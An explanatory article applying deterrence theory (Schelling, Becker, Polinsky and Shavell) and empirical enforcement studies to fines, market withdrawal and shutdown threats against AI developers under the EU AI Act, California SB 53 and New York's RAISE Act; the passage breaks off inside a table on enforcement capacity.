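# Threats of penalties and shutdown in AI governance when enforcement is uncertain or divided

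## What a deterrent threat consists of, and who makes such threats over AI

Governments regulate the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models (developers) largely by threatening them. A developer that hides a serious safety incident, or refuses officials access to a model, risks a fine. In the European Union, the authorities can also ask it to take the model off the market, and California's governor has proposed emergency shutdown orders. Under other proposals, a state that breaks an agreement on AI, or races ahead of its rivals, might face economic sanctions or the sabotage of its data centres.

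These threats are new, and most have little or no record of use. Several would also hurt the government that carried them out, which might lose a useful product or start a quarrel with an ally. But theorists spent decades studying whether threats of this kind change behaviour, with nuclear weapons in mind. In their terms, the target is the developer or state whose behaviour the threat is meant to change, and the enforcer is the authority, state or coalition that would carry it out.

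### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish the target if it goes ahead. Compellence means making a target act, or stop acting, by threatening to punish it if it does not comply. The word "compellence" comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who offered it "for want of a better word" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

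Schelling distinguishes deterring from compelling by timing and by who has to move first. An enforcer that wants to deter lays a minefield and waits, indefinitely if necessary, and the target decides whether to enter it. An enforcer that wants to compel has to act, or commit itself to acting, and then keep going until the target gives way, so it needs a form of pressure that it can itself bear for that long. It also needs a deadline near enough to give the target a reason to move but far enough away that the target can comply. Its demand is usually less clear than a deterrent one, because "go back" leaves open how far, while "stop where you are" is plain enough.

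Schelling noticed that stopping something already under way has much of the character of compellence, even when the enforcer calls it deterrence. An order to withdraw a model that millions of people already use is an example. The enforcer must set a date, decide whether the order covers older versions and customers' copies, and face complaints from people who relied on the model. A rule against releasing an untested model can remain in law without the enforcer doing any of this.

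Reporting duties, which make up a good deal of current AI law, fit awkwardly into the distinction between deterrence and compellence. They require someone to write and submit a report, and demanding an act is compellence by definition. But the enforcer waits, as in deterrence, and the statute sets the deadline. The label matters less than who has to act next and who bears the burden in the meantime.

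A threat also differs from plain force. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling gives jail as an example of something that can be either. If jail is meant to keep criminals off the street, it succeeds when many people are behind bars, but if it is meant to frighten people out of crime, it succeeds when few are. A shutdown order can also be either. Switching off a dangerous model removes it whatever its developer thinks, whereas the prospect of a shutdown works only through what the developer believes and wants.

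### The five parts of a threat

A hypothetical rule requires a developer to report every serious safety incident within fifteen days or pay a €10 million fine. It can change what the developer does only if five conditions are met.

To comply with the **demand**, the developer has to know what counts as a serious incident. Schelling adds that a target may also need to be told what the enforcer does *not* want. A vague limit encourages small violations that gradually grow, with no single step large enough to provoke a response.

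**Detection.** Someone has to find out that a rule has been broken. This is difficult with a reporting rule, because the violation is a failure to report. California's *SB 53*, which covers frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones), partly addresses this problem. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which both developers and members of the public can report a critical safety incident. An outsider or a disgruntled engineer can then report an incident that the developer has not disclosed.

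An official who knows of a violation still has to decide whether to punish it, which takes staff and may bring a lawsuit. A threat is credible if the target believes the enforcer would carry it out. According to Schelling, some threats are persuasive without any effort, some have to be made persuasive, and some will look like bluffs whatever the enforcer does. He also held that a threat can work even when carrying it out would hurt the enforcer. A truck driver stops for a pedestrian who steps into a busy road, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the truck. But the driver has to believe that the pedestrian will keep walking, and an enforcer with a lot to lose has trouble convincing the target that it will go through with the punishment.

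How well a **penalty** deters depends on its expected value, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the punishment. If the enforcer detects one violation in five and fines half of those it detects, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and a €10 million fine has an expected value of €1 million. Strictly, the chance and size should be the developer's own estimates, because a diligent agency that developers believe is lax deters them about as well as a lax one.

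**Assurance** is the target's belief that it will escape punishment if it complies, and it is the part people most easily forget. Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" is a deterrent threat only if it carries the implicit promise not to shoot someone who stops. Reporting rules are prone to lack this assurance, since an honest report shows the authorities where to look. Suppose a developer that hides an incident has a 10% chance of a €10 million fine, while one that reports it has a 5% chance of the same fine for having let the incident happen. Reporting then has an expected cost of €500,000, which cuts the incentive to report from €1 million to €500,000. If the chance of a fine after reporting is also 10%, the incentive is zero, and raising the fine doesn't help because it raises the expected loss equally in both cases.

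Schelling thought that deterrent threats have an advantage because each day that the target behaves and nothing happens to it confirms the promise not to punish good behavior. The promise behind a compellent demand, for example that a target who moves back a mile won't be told to move back a second, is much harder to prove beforehand. He observed that even libraries and tax offices offer forgiveness when they try to coerce people into returning books or paying arrears.

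### Uncertain and divided enforcement

The decision to punish can be weak in two ways that look alike in the statistics. The fifteen-day rule will do for both.

Suppose first that a single agency enforces the rules and has only enough staff to audit one developer in five each year. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it fines every violation it finds. A developer that has broken the rules cannot tell whether it will be audited this year, so it puts the chance of a fine at 20%. This is uncertain enforcement, meaning that the target cannot tell whether the enforcer will detect and punish a violation.

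Enforcement is divided when several bodies share or contest the decision to punish, and they disagree. Suppose the state hires enough auditors to catch every concealed incident, but a safety agency and an industry ministry must both approve any fine. The safety agency would fine every concealed incident. The ministry has announced that an incident does not merit a fine if it harmed nobody outside the company. If one in five concealed incidents did cause outside harm, 20% of violations still end in a fine.

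The average risk is the same, but a developer will respond differently. With the understaffed agency, every concealed incident carries a one-in-five risk of a fine. With the divided authorities, the developer knows which concealed incidents will bring a fine and which will not, so it will report the harmful ones and conceal the near misses, which a safety regulator would want to hear about early. More auditors would help the understaffed agency but would not remove the ministry's veto.

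The effect of a threat also depends on how many enforcers must agree to punish. The arrangement above is a joint-consent rule, which requires all of them, or a qualified majority, to agree. Under a single-actor rule, any enforcer can punish alone, so the ministry could no longer block a fine. This makes the threat more credible but the assurance less reliable, because a developer that relied on the ministry's announcement and kept quiet about a near miss would owe the safety agency €10 million. In real cases, enforcement is often both uncertain and divided, since division itself creates uncertainty when a developer cannot guess which authority will prevail.

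### The threats in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed threat against developers. *Article 101* allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its answer, and the Court of Justice may later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. When setting the amount, the Commission must also take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice, which gives a cooperative company some assurance, though nothing close to immunity.

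The threat of market withdrawal is weaker than it sounds. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the penalty for refusing, under Article 101, is again a fine. A rich developer could in principle treat the fine as the price of staying on the market, at least for a while.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR notes that providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and that the Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". So far, the powers are known to have been used only to question companies. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received the first information requests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter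 #115*, cites a report that the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic were asked further questions about recent safety incidents.

American threats come mainly from the states. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AI legislation database AGORA, records that California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 with civil penalties for violations. The law caps them at $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. New York's RAISE Act sets similar amounts. Newer bills charge by the day, so the penalty grows until the developer complies. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* calculates that a repeat violation under the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 could cost $90 million over 30 days. Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced a bill in the US Senate, according to PYMNTS's *AI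 Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Mills gives its maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation per day, or $7.5 million over 30 days. The bill lapses with the present Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

California's shutdown authority is further from being law. It is one of the recommendations that the Governor of California (2026) published in November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, along with a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Uuk describes a renewed European push for a global AI pact, with no penalty yet attached.

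| Threat | Enforcer | Target | Demand | Penalty | Legal status | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, fines | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | Meet the Act's duties; give information and model access | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | In force | Information requests |
| EU AI Act, market withdrawal | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model on request | Same fine for refusal | In force | None known |
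| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | Up to $1m per violation | In force | None known |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for repeats | Effective 1 January 2027 | Not yet in effect |
| New York RAISE Act 2.0 | New York State | Developers with over $1bn of model spending in three years | Add yearly outside audits and quarterly research reports | Up to $1m a day, then $3m a day for repeats | Bill | Not in force |
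| Schatz-Warner bill | US federal government | Developers of advanced AI | Meet the standards of a new AI Safety Board | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Bill | Not in force |
| California shutdown authority | State of California | AI companies | Shut a model down on the state's order | The shutdown itself | Recommendation | Not in force |
| White House accord | None | Six signatory companies | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No legal penalty | Voluntary | Not applicable |
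| Global AI pact | None named | States | Common rules on AI | None named | Under discussion | Not applicable |
| Sabotage between states | Rival states | States racing for advanced AI | Halt or slow the project | Damage to data centres or models | Outside any AI statute | None established |

The last column is hard to interpret. Schelling wrote that "successful threats are those that do not have to be carried out", so if every developer complied out of fear, there would be no punishments to record. There would also be none if developers ignored the rules and nobody checked, or if officials checked but could not agree on what to do. Because a count of fines cannot distinguish these cases, the evidence has to show whether a threat changes how developers and states behave when they think punishment is unlikely, when punishment would also hurt the enforcer, or when it has to wait for authorities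 that disagree.

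## When a possible penalty outweighs the gain from breaking a rule

In the simplest case, a single enforcer threatens a known fine against a developer that will probably get away with breaking the rule. Whether the threat works is then mostly a matter of arithmetic, which comes from the American economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice under risk. He argued that people turn to crime because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, so he saw no need for a special psychology of criminals.

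He wrote the value of an offence to the offender as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is what the offence brings in, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the chance of conviction, and U stands for how much the offender values a given sum. The offender goes ahead if this comes to more than he could get by using his time and resources in some other way. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome, and so values a certain €1 million and a one-in-ten chance of €10 million equally. For such a person the expression shrinks to Y − pf, and (if he has nothing better to do) he offends whenever the gain is larger than p × f, the expected penalty.

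### Adding wrongful fines and delay

Becker's p combines detection with the decision to punish. Call this combined chance v, and call the fine S.

A developer that follows the rule may also be fined by mistake. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), a survey by the American law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell, includes such mistakes in the model. If c is the chance that a compliant developer is fined, then complying costs c × S on average, while breaking the rule costs v × S and brings in a gain of G. Only the difference between the two costs deters the developer from breaking the rule, as with the developer in the previous section that risked a fine for reporting honestly.

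Fines also arrive late. If d is today's value to the developer of a euro that it will pay on the day of the fine, a risk-neutral developer complies when

(v − c) × S × d ≥ G

G has to include the developer's whole gain from breaking the rule, which is the compliance cost it avoids plus any advantage over rivals, minus what it spends on hiding the violation.

A developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion, for example, could be fined up to €1.5 billion under the EU's 3% cap. Suppose the European Commission would detect a violation with probability 0.2 and would then impose the maximum fine with probability 0.25. (Both probabilities are invented, and a smaller fine would make the threat weaker.) Then v is 0.05 and the expected penalty is €75 million, or 0.15% of turnover.

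If honest developers run a 1% risk of the same fine, complying has an expected cost of €15 million and the deterrent difference falls to €60 million. If the fine comes three years later, a discount rate of 10% a year makes d about 0.75 and reduces the threat's value to €45 million. A company desperate for capital might discount at 20%, which reduces it to about €35 million. Growth can increase the threat. If the cap is based on turnover at the time of the decision and the developer's turnover has doubled by then, the maximum fine doubles too.

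Suppose the violation is worth €300 million. Then v would have to reach 0.21 with an immediate fine, or about 0.28 if the fine comes three years later and is discounted at 10% a year. Both values are between four and six times the starting figure. For comparison, Polinsky and Shavell cite a 13.8% likelihood of arrest for burglary in the United States and a 1.7% audit rate for individual tax returns there in 1995.

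Regulators of advanced AI have one advantage over the police because they have very few companies to watch. The Commission could examine every large developer every year, but this would help less than one would expect. The figures above correspond to an agency that examines one developer in five and fines a quarter of the guilty ones it examines and one in twenty of the innocent ones. If it examined all of them and changed nothing else, v would be 0.25 and c would be 0.05. The threat would be worth exactly €300 million with an immediate fine, and about €225 million with the delay. To strengthen the threat further, the agency would have to become more willing to punish or better at telling guilty developers from innocent ones.

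### Why the enforcer can't just raise the fine

Inspectors cost money and larger fines cost almost nothing, so the obvious way to strengthen deterrence is to raise the fine. Becker saw that if offenders are risk-neutral, an authority can cut the chance of conviction, raise the punishment in proportion and get the same deterrence for less money. Polinsky and Shavell show that in the basic model, the best fine takes everything the offender owns, and the authority spends correspondingly little on finding offenders. They also give many reasons not to go that far.

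In the example, offsetting a €300 million gain at the original odds would take a fine of €7.5 billion, or about €10 billion with the delay. That is 15% to 20% of turnover, far above the EU's cap. At the same odds, California's maximum of $1 million per violation amounts to an expected penalty of $40,000, before accounting for any delay.

A legislature can raise the cap on fines, but a company can't pay more than it has. For example, a young developer with a turnover of €100 million would face the EU's €15 million ceiling. At the same odds, its expected fine would be at most €600,000, while investors may value its next model in the billions. A much higher ceiling might bankrupt the developer, and raising a fine beyond what it has adds no deterrence. When fines reach this limit for individual offenders, economists turn to prison. The nearest equivalent in AI law is a threat to the product itself.

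Limited assets matter most where the possible harm is enormous. No developer could pay for a catastrophe, so a fine imposed only after the harm can't be large enough. Polinsky and Shavell describe a partial solution. Suppose a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. An authority can fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using it at all. Both fines create the same incentive, but the owner is more likely to have $1 million. Rules that penalise a developer for skipping a test or hiding an incident work the same way. However, somebody has to estimate the expected harm beforehand, and for advanced AI that is largely guesswork.

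Courts may also balk. Becker mentioned that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict, and the effect on the formula can be perverse. Suppose that doubling the fine to €3 billion makes the authorities half as likely to punish a violation they have detected, while the risk of a wrongful fine stays at 1%. Then v falls to 0.025, and the threat is worth €45 million where it used to be worth €60 million. The harsher law deters less. (If wrongful fines also became half as common, the threat would be worth the same €60 million as before.)

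Large penalties also affect developers that would have complied anyway. Polinsky and Shavell show that when officials measure compliance imprecisely, people often exceed the standard to avoid being wrongly found in violation, and the risk of such a finding can also drive them out of the activity. With a fine of €7.5 billion, a 1% risk of wrongful punishment has an expected cost of €75 million. A compliant developer might respond by reporting every trivial malfunction as a serious incident, which would overwhelm the regulator, or by keeping an acceptable model out of Europe.

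Very high fines for lesser offences also leave little room to punish worse conduct more severely. A developer that has missed a reporting deadline should still have a reason to report late, but if lateness already carries the maximum fine, the developer may as well hide the incident. Economists call the incentive to stop at the lesser offence marginal deterrence. This is a reason to keep most fines well below the maximum, so the worked example seems optimistic in assuming the maximum fine.

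This reasoning assumes that developers are risk-neutral. A 5% chance of a €1.5 billion fine and a 50% chance of a €150 million fine have the same expected value, but a cautious board would fear the larger, less likely fine more, and a founder who likes risk would fear it less. People with judicial experience commonly say that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker pointed out that in his model this holds only for offenders who like risk. Whether it holds for companies is an empirical question, and the next section covers the field evidence.

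Polinsky and Shavell ask what fine would lead people to break a rule only when their gain exceeds the whole cost to society. Their answer is the harm divided by the overall chance of punishment, plus the cost of imposing the fine (with a further term for the investigation). With a harm of €300 million and v at 0.05, the first part is €6 billion. If imposing the fine would also cost the enforcer's country €1 billion in lost services or trade retaliation, the fine should rise to €7 billion. So in theory a punishment should be larger when it hurts the punisher. But the formula treats v as fixed, and an enforcer that expects to lose €1 billion is less likely to carry out the punishment, so the cost that justifies a higher S also lowers v.

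### Penalties that make concealment pay

The formula treats v and S as numbers that an authority can set independently. Polinsky and Shavell assume the same, but concede in a footnote that high sanctions may lead people to try harder to avoid detection. This simplification may be tolerable for burglary, but it is a poor one for AI because much of the evidence a regulator could use to detect a violation is in the developer's own files.

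The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to models, but its officials have to know what to ask for, and developers decide what their engineers write down.

Suppose a developer could cut its risk of punishment from 5% to 2% by keeping incidents out of written records and restricting who knows about them. That reduction is worth €45 million to the developer if the fine is €1.5 billion and €225 million if it is €7.5 billion, so the larger fine justifies spending up to five times as much on concealment. Doubling a fine improves deterrence only if the gap between v and c shrinks by less than half as a result, and nobody knows whether that is true of AI developers.

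EU law partly addresses this problem because, as WSGR notes, failing to supply accurate information or the required access may itself lead to a fine. This helps when the regulator asks a precise question and can check the answer against other evidence, such as an employee's account or its own tests, but it does little about an incident that nobody outside the company has heard of. Enforcers in other fields have tried reducing the penalty for those who report themselves, an option discussed in a later section on reluctant enforcers.

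### What a few weeks' lead is worth

So far G has been €300 million, a figure chosen for convenience. For a developer that skips a safety test to release a model three weeks before its rival, G could be almost any amount.

Suppose a company has an annual turnover of €50 billion. If an early release raises its revenue by 5% for three weeks, it brings in about €144 million before costs. If the three-week lead instead wins customers who stay for a year and add 1% to turnover, and 60% of what they pay is profit, the gain is €300 million. The developer may also believe that whoever builds the most capable systems first will win a market worth €1 trillion. A three-week lead that raises its chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point would then be worth €1 billion, and one that raises it by a full point would be worth €10 billion.

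With an immediate fine of €1.5 billion and a 1% risk of wrongful punishment, deterrence requires a v of about 0.11 under the sales estimate and 0.68 under the €1 billion estimate. If the gain is €10 billion, the fine can't deter the developer even if punishment is certain. A sensible executive might make the assumptions behind any of the four figures, and there seems to be no published measurement that would settle which is closest to the truth. What developers pay for speed, such as a premium to get chips a month early, might be a better guide than their forecasts. Those payments would show only what developers believed the time was worth when they bought it, but deterrence depends on that belief.

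The gain from breaking a rule also depends on which firm is ahead. In the race model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms advance their capabilities while a safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises more slowly. In the pattern of behaviour the paper studies, the firm behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. A fine that only reinforces what the leader already planned to do might not deter the follower, and the two firms can change places between one model release and the next. An enforcer with a single schedule of fines is therefore trying to outweigh a gain that keeps changing and that it can't observe.

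### Rules that a developer or state can decline

The formula predicts whether a target subject to a rule will follow it. Sometimes the target can avoid the rule altogether. A state can refuse to sign an agreement, and a developer can decline a voluntary code or stay out of a market. A harsh penalty can then fail by discouraging the target from joining.

A small extension of the model shows how. A developer can join a scheme and follow its rules, join and secretly cheat, or stay out. Membership is worth V to it, perhaps because members can sell to governments or because their rivals are bound too. Following the rules costs K. Staying out is worth zero. Delay is left aside, so following beats cheating if (v − c) × S is at least G, as before. Joining honestly beats staying out if

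V − K − c × S ≥ 0

To meet both conditions, the fine must be at least G / (v − c) to deter cheats, but at most (V − K) / c for honest developers to join.

Suppose V is €200 million, K is €100 million, G is €300 million (including the €100 million saved by breaking the rules), S is €1.5 billion and c is 0.01. Let v be 0.25, far higher than in the earlier example, because otherwise everyone would cheat. Any fine between €1.25 billion and €10 billion then satisfies both conditions. The table shows how much better off the developer is following the rules than cheating, and joining than staying out, when one number changes at a time.

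| Change | Following over cheating | Joining over staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None | +€60m | +€85m |
| Fine 50% lower | −€120m | +€92.5m |
| Fine 50% higher | +€240m | +€77.5m |
| Chance of punishing a cheat 50% lower | −€127.5m | +€85m |
| Risk of wrongful punishment 50% higher | +€52.5m | +€77.5m |
| Gain from cheating 50% higher | −€90m | +€85m |
| Value of membership 50% lower | +€60m | −€15m |

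A higher fine deters cheating but also makes joining less attractive. Better detection deters cheating without making honest members worse off, and fewer wrongful fines both strengthen deterrence and make joining more attractive. With these numbers, the scheme is much more likely to fail because the fine is too small, detection is too rare or membership is not worth having than because the fine is too large. That conclusion depends on c, the chance that an honest member is wrongly fined, being small. If one honest member in ten were wrongly fined, joining would not pay at any fine above €1 billion.

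Membership may also be worth more when more competitors belong. Suppose it would be worth €400 million if the scheme covered all the computing capacity used for advanced AI, and proportionately less if it covered only part. With a €1.5 billion fine, joining is worthwhile once the scheme covers about 29% of that capacity. With a €7.5 billion fine, the threshold rises to about 44%, which makes a severe regime harder to start.

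This calculation is weak because it considers one developer making one decision, with every other number fixed. In a real scheme, G would grow with every rival that stayed outside and kept racing. The EU's rules are also mandatory for anyone selling in Europe, so the value of "membership" includes all the profit from European customers. Few large developers would give that up to escape a 1% risk. The participation condition is a more serious obstacle for a treaty between states or a code with real penalties.

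### Sanctions inside a race

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have built a series of evolutionary game theory models in which rivals respond to one another and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Two teams race towards a large prize. In every round, each team either develops safely or skips precautions to move faster. Skipping precautions raises the chance of a disaster that wipes out the responsible team's winnings.

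*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives example values that show the pressure to be unsafe. An unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and, whatever its rival does, earns 1.4 units more per round. The race lasts 100 rounds on average, and the prize is 10,000 units. If the chance of disaster is above 78%, teams learn to be safe without any regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe, but unsafe play spreads. Below 33%, unsafe play is best for the teams as a group, and punishing it reduces useful innovation.

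In this model, a sanction slows both the offender and the team that imposes it. Even a sanction that slows both equally can help. If it is strong enough to halt both, safe teams that punish have the advantage over unsafe ones throughout the range where regulation is needed. This is somewhat encouraging for enforcers who would hurt themselves by carrying out a threat. However, the punishing teams are programmed to carry out the threat every time, so the model leaves out the doubt that makes such threats weak.

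Han and colleagues also tried something closer to a fine, in which unsafe teams risk losing their earnings in each round. This didn't change their conclusions, probably because an unsafe team earns at most 2.4 units in a round and is racing for a prize of 10,000. Fines linked to turnover have a similar problem when developers are competing for a future market much larger than their present sales. Penalties that delay a developer, such as a postponed release, take away the time it broke the rule to gain.

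The warning about over-regulation deserves less weight because the model defines "best for the group" as best for the racing teams and assumes that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. People living near the laboratory would judge a chance of disaster just under 33% very differently from the teams.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to addressing whether teams would join an agreement. Before racing, teams may promise each other to develop safely. Only those that promise and then cheat face a sanction, either from the other team or from an outside institution. Teams that take risks without having made a promise are not punished. Compared with punishing all unsafe teams, this produced more safety in the middle range and avoided suppressing harmless risk-taking. Joining is attractive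 because it secures the rival's restraint, as many of the safe teams develop safely only if the other side commits too. This encouraging result depends on the sanction never falling on a team that kept its promise, which is why a heavy penalty doesn't deter honest teams from joining here, although it does in the participation model.

In later models, the regulator also makes choices. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators decide whether to enforce the rules, and users may decide whether to trust AI systems according to the regulators' reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites an earlier finding that effective regulation required users to base their trust on how effective the regulators were. This means v may stay low unless somebody notices and cares. *Trust or Check?* (2026) takes the strength of punishment as given and finds, as one would expect, that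 strong punishment favours safe development in the long run, while unsafe developers persist or even take over under weak enforcement. As *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out, most of this work is limited by its focus on winner-takes-all races, which AI development need not resemble.

Han has also tested the race with human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants and varied the maximum risk of a setback from playing unsafe (10%, 60% or 90%). The risk grew with the share of rounds in which a participant had played unsafe. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafe, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and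 tended to do so more when they were behind. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regression models.

The experiment used a setback rather than a fine, and nobody decided whether to impose it. Risk may still have mattered, since the contrast with the 10% group was larger. But if developers behave at all like these participants, raising an already substantial penalty may change their behavior less than showing each developer that its rivals are complying too.

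## How rare enforcement affects compliance

Offenders seem to respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty, whereas a risk-neutral developer would be deterred equally by doubling the chance of a fine or doubling the fine. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes an essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". The research includes before-and-after studies of events such as police crackdowns, comparisons of crime and punishment rates between places, and surveys that ask people how likely they think they are to be caught. Most of it is about individuals, and much of it is about street crime.

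Nagin's finding is about the chance of being caught, which is only part of the chance of being punished. One explanation is that getting caught harms people before any court sentences them, because family, neighbours and employers find out. A company is harmed in a similar way when its customers, investors and staff learn of a violation. An authority that publicly establishes a violation but never agrees on a fine may therefore still deter companies a little.

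Another explanation for the advantage of certainty is psychological. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, described American criminal justice as a system that misses most offences or punishes them trivially, then hands out very severe sentences almost at random and usually long afterwards. He thought this would work on perfectly rational offenders, but that many real ones are impulsive, care too much about the present and gamble to avoid losses. A developer with a board and a legal department is presumably closer to rational. If impulsiveness explains most of the advantage, a rare but enormous fine could work better on an AI company than on a burglar.

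In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2025) argues that the perceived risk of punishment typically has weak effects, and that other approaches are at least as powerful and cost less. His argument is about individuals, but it may also apply to AI companies, where individuals decide whether to record an incident.

### An experiment on Danish taxpayers

Police and regulators usually go where they expect trouble, so simply comparing heavily and lightly policed places can make enforcement look ineffective. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, avoided this problem with an experiment in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 individual filers and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

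People hardly ever evaded tax on income that an employer or bank had already reported to the tax authority, but they evaded a substantial share of the tax on income that only they reported. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of their self-reported income. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that employers and banks reported, where there was almost nothing to correct.

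The experiment is good evidence that a credible threat of detection changes behaviour, at least for a year or so among Danish taxpayers. It also suggests that collecting information from third parties is a cheaper way to get compliance. A safety incident recorded only in a developer's own logs resembles income that only the taxpayer knows about. A large purchase of chips or cloud computing is more like a salary, because the seller also has a record of it. Rules about how much computing power a developer uses should therefore need fewer audits than rules about safety incidents.

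### Fines on American paper mills

The most detailed evidence on companies comes from Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), which studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report every month how much of two common pollutants they discharged into rivers and lakes, so the researchers could see violations that no inspector had found.

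Fines were rare, with 24 fines for 423 violations, or about one for every 18, and the average fine was $48,000. Even so, Shimshack and Ward estimated that an additional fine reduced the statewide probability of a violation by about 64% over the following year and by about 27% in the year after that. The first-year estimates for individual states ranged from 31% to 75%. Most of the effect was on mills that had not been fined. Adding the extra effect on the fined mill raised the first-year reduction only to 67%, and this extra effect was not statistically significant.

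The timing of the fines makes it less likely that violations fell only because mills were recovering from an unusually bad spell. Fines came more than five months after the violation on average, while a mill's bad spells tended to fade within about three months. A comparison without the statistical adjustments also found 62% fewer violations in years after a fine. However, there were few fines, and only eight of the 23 regulatory authorities imposed any, so a few unusual states could have a large influence on the result.

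The study provides less evidence about severity. A 1% larger fine was associated with 0.11% fewer violations, which would mean about 7% fewer if the fine doubled. But the researchers counted a year without fines as a fine of zero, so this estimate probably reflects whether there was a fine more than how large it was. Shimshack and Ward also cite a study by the economist Sarah Stafford, who found fewer hazardous-waste violations after the maximum penalty rose, so severity may well matter to companies.

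Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills, and an additional inspection did much less than an additional fine. If AI developers respond the same way, the European Commission's information requests and compliance dialogues won't deter much until a fine follows one of them.

### Why other firms respond to a fine

Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that mills don't know how strict their regulator is, so they watch how it treats their neighbours. For example, suppose a developer thinks its regulator is equally likely to be strict, and fine 30% of violations, or lax, and fine 2%. It estimates its own risk of a fine for a violation at 16%. Then a competitor is fined for breaking the rule. Because a strict regulator is 15 times as likely to have imposed that fine, the developer becomes about 94% confident that the regulator is strict, and its risk estimate rises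 to 28%. If its break-even risk is 20%, that single fine is enough to change its behaviour. If the competitor had broken the rule without being fined, the estimate would have fallen only to about 14%.

The same fine has little effect on a developer that is already confident about how strict the regulator is. A developer that was 99% sure the regulator was lax would raise its estimate of the chance of being fined from about 2% to 6% and keep breaking the rule. One that was sure the regulator was strict would already have been complying.

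Other firms also learn little from a fine if its circumstances look unusual. Suppose the Commission fines a developer for refusing to hand over a document. Another developer that has handed over everything but skipped a safety test might learn only that it should respond to the Commission's requests. The effect of a fine also fades, as it did for the mills in the second year, because staff leave and firms wonder whether the regulator has changed.

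Competition between firms can reverse a penalty's effect on other plants. Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, studied several hundred large American manufacturers covered by the Clean Water Act. A penalty reduced pollution at other plants under the same state regulator, including plants in other industries. But it increased pollution at plants in the same industry and geographic area that answered to a different regulator. This is probably because the penalised plant produces less and its competitors expand. Competitors under the same regulator also become more afraid of a fine, and in the data this deterrent effect was larger than the effect of expansion. Competitors under a different regulator can expand without that added fear. Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that as much as 70% of the improvement at other plants within the state could be lost this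 way.

Any developer that sells in Europe can expect to answer to the Commission, so a European fine should frighten most large developers. A rule that binds only some competitors is more likely to give the others an advantage. If it delays one developer's model by a month, a rival it doesn't cover gains customers and has more reason to hurry. An enforcer that looked only at the punished developer would miss this effect and count the case as a success.

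### When violators outnumber the available punishments

The chance of punishment depends on how many other firms are breaking the rule, as well as on the regulator's character. Suppose an authority has the staff to punish five violators a year, 100 firms are subject to its rule, and each is willing to break it if the risk of punishment is below 20%.

| Firms breaking the rule | Risk for each | What they prefer |
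|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | Keep violating |
| 50 | 10% | Keep violating |
| 30 | 17% | Keep violating |
| 25 | 20% | Indifferent |
| 20 | 25% | Comply |
| 5 | 100% | Comply |

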